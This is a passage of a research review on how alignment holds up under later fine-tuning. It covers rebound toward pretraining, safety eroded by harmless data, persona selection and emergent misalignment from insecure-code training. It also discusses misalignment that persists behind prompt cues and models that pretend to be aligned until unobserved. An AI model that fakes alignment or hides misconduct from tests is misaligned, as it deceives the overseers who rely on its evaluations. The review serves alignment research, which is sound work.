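Ji and colleagues derived elasticity from a theorem about compression and also looked for it in real models. Their first experiment tested for what they call resistance, a model's tendency to keep its pretrained distribution. They fine-tuned a base model for one epoch on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a snapshot after each part. Each snapshot then answered held-out prompts, and its answers became training data for the other snapshots. In forward training, an earlier snapshot is trained on a later one's answers. In inverse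 training, a later snapshot is trained on an earlier one's. If models show resistance, inverse training should be easier and have lower loss.

Training back towards an earlier snapshot gave a lower loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons, which covered three datasets and three Llama models. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, training the third snapshot back towards the first gave a loss of 0.167, against 0.235 for the forward direction. Most gaps were smaller, with a median of about 8% of the forward loss. On safety data, the dataset most closely related to values, six of the nine gaps were under 3%.

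The direction of the result is consistent, but it has other possible causes. The loss on a set of answers can't fall below the answers' own entropy, so a snapshot that produces more predictable text is an easier target, whatever its relation to pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare the raw losses without subtracting this floor. The third snapshot was also trained on the data that produced the first, plus later data that the first was not trained on. Training it back toward the first therefore returns it to familiar material, and a model with hardly any pretraining might show the same asymmetry. The comparisons also don't include training a snapshot back to the base model.

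In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. In one version the examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and a classifier measured how often the model continued a review favourably. In the other they were safe and unsafe answers, and a separate safety model scored the fine-tuned model's answers. Models trained on more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster when the negative training began, before slowing and levelling off. Ji and colleagues attribute the quick fall to rebound and the levelling off to resistance near the pretrained distribution.

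The one-weight model produces much of this without any pull towards pretraining. The base model is at 0, the optimum for positive data is at 1 and the optimum for negative data is at −1. With $\eta h = 0.01$, a model trained for 100 positive steps reaches 0.63 and one trained for 500 reaches 0.99. Fifty negative steps then lower the first by 0.65 and the second by 0.79. The model with more positive training falls faster because it starts further from the negative optimum, and both slow down as they approach it.

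Ji and colleagues report that the models with more positive training fell faster and ended up with worse scores than the others after the negative data. The one-weight model doesn't explain the worse final scores, because every step shrinks both distances by the same factor, so the second curve never drops below the first. A simple spring settling back to rest doesn't produce a crossing either. Something about the longer positive training must have changed how the model responds to later updates.

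Ji and colleagues then varied model size and the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Among checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion pretraining tokens, the later ones showed the same pattern. So did checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens, which they tested only on film reviews. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also rebounded, as did models whose fine-tuning they reversed with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning.

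The TinyLlama comparison is the paper's most direct test of the resistance claim, because pretraining varies thirtyfold while the fine-tuning data stays the same. But checkpoints from a single run differ in more than token count. Later ones are better models and may learn more from each example, positive or negative. They may also come from a part of the run with a lower learning rate, which can alter the curvature $h$ around the weights. A larger $\eta h$ would produce a fast fall followed by a slow one.

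In a reversed experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Qwen models on negative reviews first and positive ones second. The models rebounded in that direction too, and larger models rebounded more strongly. The effect therefore isn't specific to good behaviour, and a developer might use it to repair a model that has learned bad behaviour. The result would also be expected if recent fine-tuning of any kind were easy to reverse.

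An experimenter would have to compare the model's outputs with the base model's, preferably on prompts unrelated to the second-stage data, to distinguish a return to pretrained behaviour from mere forgetting.

### A baseline score without the baseline model

A later study separates these possibilities better. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. The gradient has two parts, one raising the probability of the tokens in the training data and the other lowering the probability of whatever the model currently predicts. They call the contribution of the second part the rebound force. In the simplest case, which ignores how training on one context affects another, it is

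$$F = -\pi^+\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^+)^2 + \pi^-\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^-)^2.$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of an aligned and a non-aligned answer, and $\tilde\pi_i^+$ and $\tilde\pi_i^-$ are the probabilities of token $i$ coming next in each kind of answer. The sums are large when a few tokens have most of the probability.

Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time and spreads its unsafe answers evenly over ten opening tokens. If every safe answer opens with the same token, the force is $F = -0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. If the safe answers are also spread evenly over ten openings, $F = -0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$. The force is therefore about eleven times stronger when the safe answers share one opening. It reverses sign when the model is mostly misaligned, and the formula contains no term for the size of the pretraining corpus.

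Huang and colleagues tested both predictions on base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Safety-trained models lost their safety quickly when trained on unsafe answers, and models trained to misbehave lost that behaviour just as quickly when trained on benign data. They also built four safety datasets, ranging from one with a fixed refusal template to one with varied styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety, and this held when the later training data was ordinary Alpaca instructions. They couldn't measure the forces in models of this size, so the experiments only show behaviour consistent with the theory.

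Their last experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether the models had returned to their pretrained state. They trained models on a behaviour for different lengths of time, reversed the training until each model's score was back near the base model's, and then taught the behaviour again. Models originally trained for longer relearned it faster. This happened with safety, film-review sentiment in both directions, and emergent misalignment, where a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly.

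If the models had truly returned to the base state, they would all have relearned at the same speed. Unlike the one-weight model, real models can reach the same score with different weights, and the earlier training leaves a trace that the score doesn't measure. A safety score that drops to the base model's level is therefore weak evidence of elasticity, and it may also be a poor measure of how much the model has forgotten. The 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues did not revert in this way.

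### Longer pretraining and more sensitive weights

Longer pretraining might still make every later change more damaging. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on dialogues meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on a reasoning benchmark than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues named this effect catastrophic overtraining. They didn't find it in the 7-billion-parameter model at pretraining budgets of up to 3 trillion tokens.

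Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the OLMo checkpoints had different learning rates, which is a confound. They therefore trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the damage to the model's predictions grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. The damage from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate grew in the same way. Choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint prevented this growth on some tasks but not others.

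They explain this growing sensitivity with a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, strongest first. Let feature $n$ have strength $\sigma_n^{\rm pre}$ in the pretraining task and $\sigma_n^{\rm ft}$ in the new one. Learning it during pretraining lowers the pretraining loss by $(\sigma_n^{\rm pre})^2$. Fine-tuning then moves the feature to its new strength and raises the pretraining loss by

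$$(\sigma_n^{\rm ft} - \sigma_n^{\rm pre})^2.$$

Fine-tuning can't damage a feature the network hasn't learned, because that feature stays at zero throughout fine-tuning. Extra pretraining becomes harmful on balance once $\sigma_n^{\rm ft}$ is more than twice $\sigma_n^{\rm pre}$. For example, if $\sigma_n^{\rm pre}$ is 1 and $\sigma_n^{\rm ft}$ is 3, the network gains 1 from learning the feature and loses 4 in fine-tuning.

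Under the elasticity claim, more pretraining makes pretrained behaviour harder to displace. People sometimes cite overtraining as related evidence, but Springer and colleagues found that more pretraining made pretrained abilities easier to damage. Their result would support the ratio argument only if the same sensitivity applied to values learned in post-training, and they didn't test those values under a further round of training. The one-weight model also implies that the sensitive weights should pick up new values more readily.

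The token count may not be the main cause of the sensitivity. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured how much models' predictions changed when they perturbed the weights at different points in pretraining. SmolLM3 and Apertus were trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. Their sensitivity stayed flat during that phase and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the token count alone caused the sensitivity, it should have risen gradually over the whole run. Rofin and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

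Their account has to be consistent with the results of Springer and colleagues, whose small models grew more sensitive with more tokens even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero. The longer runs may have had more steps at low learning rates, so the two findings could be compatible. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, directly varied the number of steps at low learning rates in models with 60 million parameters. When all models were trained on 192 billion tokens, lowering the rate only over the last 5% of training led to less forgetting than lowering it over the last 20%.

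Watts and colleagues approximate forgetting by extending the quadratic model to many weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of movement. Doubling the curvature doubles the damage from the same update. In their tests the approximation usually overestimated the loss, especially after long pretraining, so it works better as a rough ceiling than as a prediction.

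They lowered the curvature with sharpness-aware minimisation, which shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. After 192 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 in models trained this way and by 0.5 in ordinary ones. For a billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, they used the method only in a 50-billion-token midtraining stage, about 1% as long as pretraining. This reduced forgetting by 31% after mathematics training and 35% after instruction tuning, but did not reduce it after training on music data.

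Other pretraining settings can also affect fine-tuning. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. These models had a higher pretraining loss than models trained with decay, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above the best models trained with decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports better fine-tuning on reasoning tasks after pretraining with stronger weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

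These studies measured capabilities, so they don't establish how long a value lasts. They show that two base models pretrained on the same number of tokens can respond very differently to later training. If this kind of fragility extends to values, a developer could reduce it without pretraining on less data.

### Which harmless data erodes safety

For values, the curvature that matters is that of the alignment loss around the post-trained weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that safety depends on a small number of directions in which this loss is very steep. A harmless fine-tuning task may not push the weights along those directions at first, but the gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the new task can bend their path towards those directions. If this drift starts from zero and accelerates steadily, the distance covered after fine-tuning for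 time $t$ is proportional to $t^2$. Since the loss grows with the square of the distance, the damage grows as $t^4$, and doubling the length of fine-tuning would multiply it by sixteen. This law describes how later training affects alignment and does not depend on a pull from the pretraining corpus.

If a few directions matter so much, some training examples should do more harm than others. Bach and colleagues found this when they selected harmless examples by the size of their gradients. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best, but lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Clipping the large gradients wasn't enough to prevent the harm, which suggests that an example's content matters as well as the size of its update.

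They also checked whether the large gradients point back towards the base model. Using only the weights that alignment had changed most, they measured the cosine similarity between each gradient and the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained ones. A cosine of 1 would mean the gradient pointed straight back to the pretrained weights, and 0 would mean the two directions were unrelated. In one set of final-layer weights in Qwen 2.5, the average was 0.119 for large-gradient examples and 0.104 for medium-gradient ones. In a comparable part of Llama 3.1, the averages were 0.104 and 0.102, and the middle layers of both models showed no difference. This is some of the most direct evidence for reversion, because it compares training updates with the direction back to the base weights. However, the similarity is slight, and it is barely different for large-gradient examples, even though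 they differ a lot from the others in the damage they do.

Removing the worst examples from the fine-tuning data may not be enough to preserve safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless data can damage safety to a similar degree even when it contains no outliers whose gradients conflict with safety. The paper locates the damage in late layers, where fine-tuning disrupts the link between the model's internal representation of a harmful request and its refusal, but leaves the representation intact. A base model that had never learned to refuse would also lack that link, but the fine-tuned model still retains more of its safety training than its answers suggest. The paper also finds that alignment makes the safety-related geometry flatter, which seems to conflict with the steep directions described in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, though the two papers may be measuring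 different things.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, looked at the alignment data instead. They trained the Llama-2-7B base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with different numbers of safety examples, then fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. They also varied how closely the safety examples resembled the later fine-tuning data in the model's internal representations. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, models trained with 5,000 similar safety examples scored 44.7% for harmfulness, compared with 39.7% for those trained with 5,000 dissimilar ones. The largest difference, 10.3 points, came when they also mixed some safety examples into the later training, much as replay does. The pattern had an exception on Alpaca, where 1,000 randomly chosen examples did worse than either 1,000 similar or 1,000 dissimilar ones.

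The number of safety examples made a larger difference:

| Safety examples | Harmfulness before later training | After Alpaca | After dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000, random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000, random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| All, about 7,800 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

With 1,000 safety examples, the benefit had vanished after training on Alpaca. With the full set, the model was still 23 points less harmful than one with no safety training. More safety data made the value more persistent, but this does not clearly support the ratio argument, because the data ratio, counted in examples, hardly changed. Hsiung and colleagues used the same base model throughout, and Alpaca's 52,000 ordinary conversations made up most of the post-training data in every case. Going from 1,000 safety examples to the full set increased the total number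 of post-training examples by only about 13%, while the number of safety examples rose almost eightfold.

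## How a small dataset can select among behaviours already learned

Hsiung and colleagues made a base model far less harmful with only about 7,800 safety examples. A base model can already continue a dangerous question with either instructions or a refusal, because its pretraining text contains plenty of both. The safety examples may therefore have taught it very little, and post-training may only need to make some behaviours learned in pretraining, such as refusal, more likely than others.

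*LIMA* (2023) proposed an early version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. As evidence, *LIMA* fine-tuned a LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In a comparison on 300 prompts, it beat a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. Human judges rated the *LIMA* model's answers equal to GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, according to an expert-written answer in *OpenScholar* (2024).

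The judges rated how good the answers were, so the result doesn't show whether the behaviour would survive further training or hold up in a moral dilemma. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also objects that such studies show that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but don't measure how much of alignment is superficial.

### The persona selection model

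In a more recent version, post-training selects a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, observe that a model can't predict novels, interviews and forum arguments well without representing the people in them, including their goals and beliefs. They call these learned characters personas. In their account, post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the finished model behaves. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

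The persona selection model predicts that training a model to give a particular answer to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way, in other respects too. For example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming that the United States had 38 states. A model can also learn a behaviour from descriptions of it. Another group trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

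Studies of models' internals also suggest that post-training draws on what a model learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Directions from early pretraining checkpoints still controlled the same traits in the fully post-trained model. Marks and colleagues cite similar evidence that post-trained models reuse most of their base models' features, but they warn that researchers will overestimate this reuse if reused features are easier to interpret than new ones.

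Post-training seems to change more than the Assistant character. In one test by Marks and colleagues, a user writes that a coin flip will decide between a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water supply, and the user's message breaks off before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. A model that had only learned to play a well-meaning Assistant should have had no preference, because the missing word was part of the user's message.

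Marks and colleagues are also unsure to what extent post-training only brings out what a model already has. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

### Log-odds and token totals

The formula for one common form of reinforcement learning shows how the base model's probabilities limit selection. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of behaviour $y$ before training and $r(y)$ its reward. The trainer looks for new probabilities $\pi$ that maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$:

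$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\rm KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one behaviour to another gains nothing, which requires $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ to be the same for every behaviour. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two behaviours $a$ and $b$, this becomes a sum:

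$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the desired behaviour earns a reward 1 higher than every alternative and $\beta = 0.1$. Training then adds 10 to its log-odds, which multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A behaviour that the base model shows 0.1% of the time rises to about 96%, but one that it shows once in a billion times rises only to about 0.002%. This limit depends on $\beta$. If the trainer halves $\beta$ to 0.05, the second behaviour reaches about 33%.

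The number of pretraining tokens does not appear in the formula. Pretraining on one trillion tokens gives the same result as pretraining on thirty trillion if the behaviour has a probability of 0.1% after either. The contents of the corpus can still matter a great deal, because they determine $\pi_0$.

Rare behaviours also face an obstacle that the formula leaves out, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model writes. The reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model scored about 717,000 answers. In a run of that size, a behaviour with a probability of 0.1% per answer would turn up about 700 times. A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion would have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of turning up at all. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the developer supplies the answers.

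Marks and colleagues discuss the idea that each example in supervised fine-tuning is evidence about which character is speaking. Suppose every example is twice as likely to come from character $a$ as from character $b$, and the model updates by Bayes' rule. Twenty examples then multiply the odds of $a$ by about a million, and thirty multiply them by about a billion. If the prior odds of $a$ were a thousand times lower, about ten more examples would make up the difference. But an example that both characters are equally likely to write leaves the odds unchanged, however often the developer repeats it. Real examples overlap and gradient descent isn't exact Bayesian updating, so these counts are far too low. The calculation still shows why a few thousand examples might be enough, and why their content matters more than their share of all tokens.

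In this arithmetic, selection is as easy to reverse as it is to achieve. The behaviour at 96% has log-odds of about 3.1. If a later trainer starts from the finished model and pushes the other way with the same strength, the behaviour returns to 0.1%. Less than a third of that push brings it down to 50%. The push needed to reach 50% would be the same if the behaviour had started at one in a billion and reached 96% through stronger training. Reversal is therefore easy under the formula, but the formula doesn't include any tendency to return to the base model.

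### A few thousand examples of insecure code

The best-known case of a small dataset with broad effects is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training code was secure or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

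The rate of misaligned answers varies a lot between models and sets of questions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it at about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

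Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Insecure code made only two of them significantly more misaligned in both runs: DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment also appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of its 40 training steps, or about 1,000 examples, but was not yet measurably misaligned.

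Training on harmful advice seems to cause misaligned answers to unrelated prompts more reliably than training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 27.3% after dangerous sports advice and 34.5% after risky financial advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate from zero to 40.7%.

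Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, compared four large models on one scale, where 100 is fully aligned:

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models. It accounts for 11 of the 32 points that Qwen3-235B lost, so about a third of that drop may be ordinary damage from fine-tuning.

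### Where the misconduct comes from

If post-training selects characters, emergent misalignment should draw on villains already learned in pretraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many separate features. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and found which features became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. The most influential feature, named the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers.

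In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to those features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for giving bad advice. Because a reward carries far less information than a written answer, they suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a similar argument by Soligo and colleagues, that optimisation finds general misconduct more easily than misconduct confined to one subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits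 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that this happens because the model already has a set of persona directions.

Selection explains only part of the effect. Costa and Vicente had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. Before fine-tuning, 19% of its ratings were at the ends of the scale. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 73% were, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Repeated answers from the same character also became less consistent. Training on insecure code seems to have made the model play all the characters more crudely, as well as making a bad character more likely.

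In the forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, a critic argued that the theory would have fitted equally well if the model had stayed friendly after training on insecure code, because most people who write such code are careless and mean no harm. Marks replied that the training code doesn't look like ordinary carelessness, since the assistant fills in a few lines and puts a security hole in them every time. Marks estimated that about a sixth of the examples include an unrequested command that gives every user of the computer full access to a file. Marks added that the theory predicts more malicious answers than the original model gave, but doesn't require most answers to be malicious. The critic still thought the theory was being fitted to the result in hindsight, and wanted predictions made in advance.

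Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closer to such a prediction. They recorded models' activations on the evaluation questions before the narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict the alignment scores afterwards. This worked for both pretrained and chat models, which suggests that the base model helps determine where the misalignment will appear.

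### Quick repairs and hidden remains

Repairing the damage can take even less data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on correct code, and about 120 examples brought misaligned answers down to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice brought them down to 0.5%, although code had caused the misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tried 12 kinds of harmful data against 12 kinds of repair data on Qwen2.5-14B. Most repairs left little misalignment, whatever had caused it, and the results were broadly similar on two smaller models.

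Part of this speed may be an artefact of answer length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared, and the second round could misalign the model again.

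Some repairs also work only for certain causes of misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested a repair that restores a particular skill. The repair reduced misalignment when the harmful training had weakened that skill, but had no effect when the misalignment came from training on bad medical advice, which had improved the skill.

Further training can also make a misaligned model pass tests without fully removing the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard questions, but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the code data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

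Mixing good and bad data in one dataset had a similar result. When 90% of the training mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the Python format raised the rate to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate in that format was still 22.3%. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained GPT-4o on a set in which 20% of the recipes were for poisonous fish dishes. The model behaved well when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

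These results count against a strict limit set by the data ratio. A few thousand examples, a tiny fraction of GPT-4o's training data, changed its conduct on unrelated subjects, and some of the change outlasted training on a later, larger dataset. If the villains came from pretraining, that would explain why the misconduct was easy to select, and someone who believes in the limit could argue that it also explains why the misconduct lasted. But a return to the base model's behaviour doesn't fit all the evidence. Schreiber and Goldstein included two base models that had never had any assistant training. In one of two runs for each model, insecure code made it significantly more misaligned than secure code did, so the training had moved it away from its pretrained behaviour.

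The same results are a problem for a developer who instils good values with a small dataset. If the data mainly raises the probability of a good character, the other characters are still in the model, and a similar amount of data may bring one of them back. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it when fine-tuned on insecure code, although they note that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Repairs are equally vulnerable to being undone, because the fast relearning that Huang and colleagues observed also applies to emergent misalignment.

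### Sincere characters and pretenders

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but argues that it will still fail for a superintelligent system. Pretraining text contains no real example of such a system, so training would have to extend the Assistant far beyond any character the base model has learned. A commenter replied that traits reinforced along the way should mostly persist. The danger, in the commenter's view, is that training might reward a character that displays virtue without caring about it. Such a character could stop behaving well once it had power, even without further training.

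People on alignment forums disagree about whether training data can shift the odds between a sincerely aligned character and one that pretends to be aligned. One side treats training as Bayesian learning, in which text that both characters would write is not evidence for either. On this view, a sincere character that starts out three times as likely as a pretender stays three times as likely, however many examples of good behaviour the developer adds. For example, the pretender might behave well until it reads a convincing argument against its developer's plan. No developer would train on that case, because anyone who had such an argument would abandon the plan.

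The other side replies that a base model learns characters from its corpus in roughly the proportions in which they appear there, so more documents about AIs behaving well should make a well-behaved AI more likely. The sceptics answer that any of those documents could describe a pretender who hasn't been caught yet. But writers seldom set up a hidden danger without revealing it, so a story that ends without a betrayal is some evidence that the character was sincere. Developers could strengthen that evidence with accounts of AIs that had years of chances to misbehave unsupervised and never took them. The main defender of this view concedes that ordinary stories of good behaviour may be only weak evidence against pretence, and that changing the odds could take a lot of data.

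How much evidence such accounts provide depends on the kind of pretender. A model that betrays its users at 1% of opportunities has only about a 0.09% chance of behaving well through 700 of them ($0.99^{700}$), so 700 opportunities without a betrayal lower the odds of this kind of pretender roughly a thousandfold. A model that betrays its users only when it is certain that nobody is testing it would behave well at every observed opportunity, so the same record wouldn't change the odds of that kind.

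The defender points out that waiting is risky for a pretender, because detection methods keep improving, and that a pretender that never acts does no harm. The sceptic grants that a model might stop distinguishing the pretender from a sincere character if it never expected to see a difference between them, but asks why it would then keep the sincere one and discard the pretender.

The disagreement is about whether developers can supply text that one of the two characters would be more likely to produce than the other. Conversations used in post-training mostly show how the Assistant behaves towards a user, and a pretender would behave the same way. A document can also describe a character's private reasons, or what it did years later when nobody was watching. The argument for training on such documents depends on their content, not on the data ratio. It also assumes that models learn roughly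 as a Bayesian would, and Marks and colleagues think the strict form of that view goes beyond the evidence. Testing whether the documents had worked would be hard too, because a pretender would choose the same answers as a sincere character in questionnaires like the one Tice and colleagues used.

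## Whether the share of the data or the number of documents matters

A developer who wants to instill a value by training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs has to decide how many to write. Suppose a million are enough to change a model pretrained on 500 billion tokens. If the effect depends on the documents' share of all the training data, a model pretrained on 5 trillion tokens would need ten million, so the number needed would grow with the pretraining corpus, much as the ratio argument implies. If the effect depends on how many relevant documents the model sees, a million would be enough again, and the ratio of pretraining to post-training data could keep rising without the developer needing more documents.

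### A final window of 500 million tokens

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for the share hypothesis in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint that had been pretrained on about 49 billion tokens. They then finished pretraining each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: ordinary web pages, web pages chosen with a different filter, mathematics, synthetic textbooks, prose about norms and AI governance, or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and then criticised or revised them. All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs.

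The DPO data rewarded general helpfulness and did not target safety, so any loss of refusal was a side effect, as in benign fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, the copy with safety text refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the copy with web text 89.5%. They were also within about a point of each other on general ability and instruction following. During DPO the web copy lost more of its refusal on all three sets of harmful requests:

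| Harmful requests from | Refusal lost, web text last | Refusal lost, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

Tests run right after supervised fine-tuning would have missed this difference. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern for a capability. Models with and without early exposure to the post-training subject performed alike after post-training but diverged after further fine-tuning.

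The result doesn't depend on DPO. Lu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the two copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web copy's refusal rate fell 16.9 points and the safety copy's fell 6.1. On a second arithmetic task, the drops were 18.2 and 10.5 points. They were 25.3 and 10.5 points when the DPO experiment was repeated on Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, although that safety copy started almost 5 points lower and so had slightly less room to fall.

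Mathematics and text from the other web filter gave no protection, and the prose about norms gave no consistent protection. That prose contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the safety copy probably hadn't just memorised phrases such as "I cannot". After DPO, the copy trained on synthetic textbooks refused about as often as the safety copy, with no statistically significant difference ($p = 0.59$). With only three seeds per copy, the test has little power, but some of the protection may not require text about safety.

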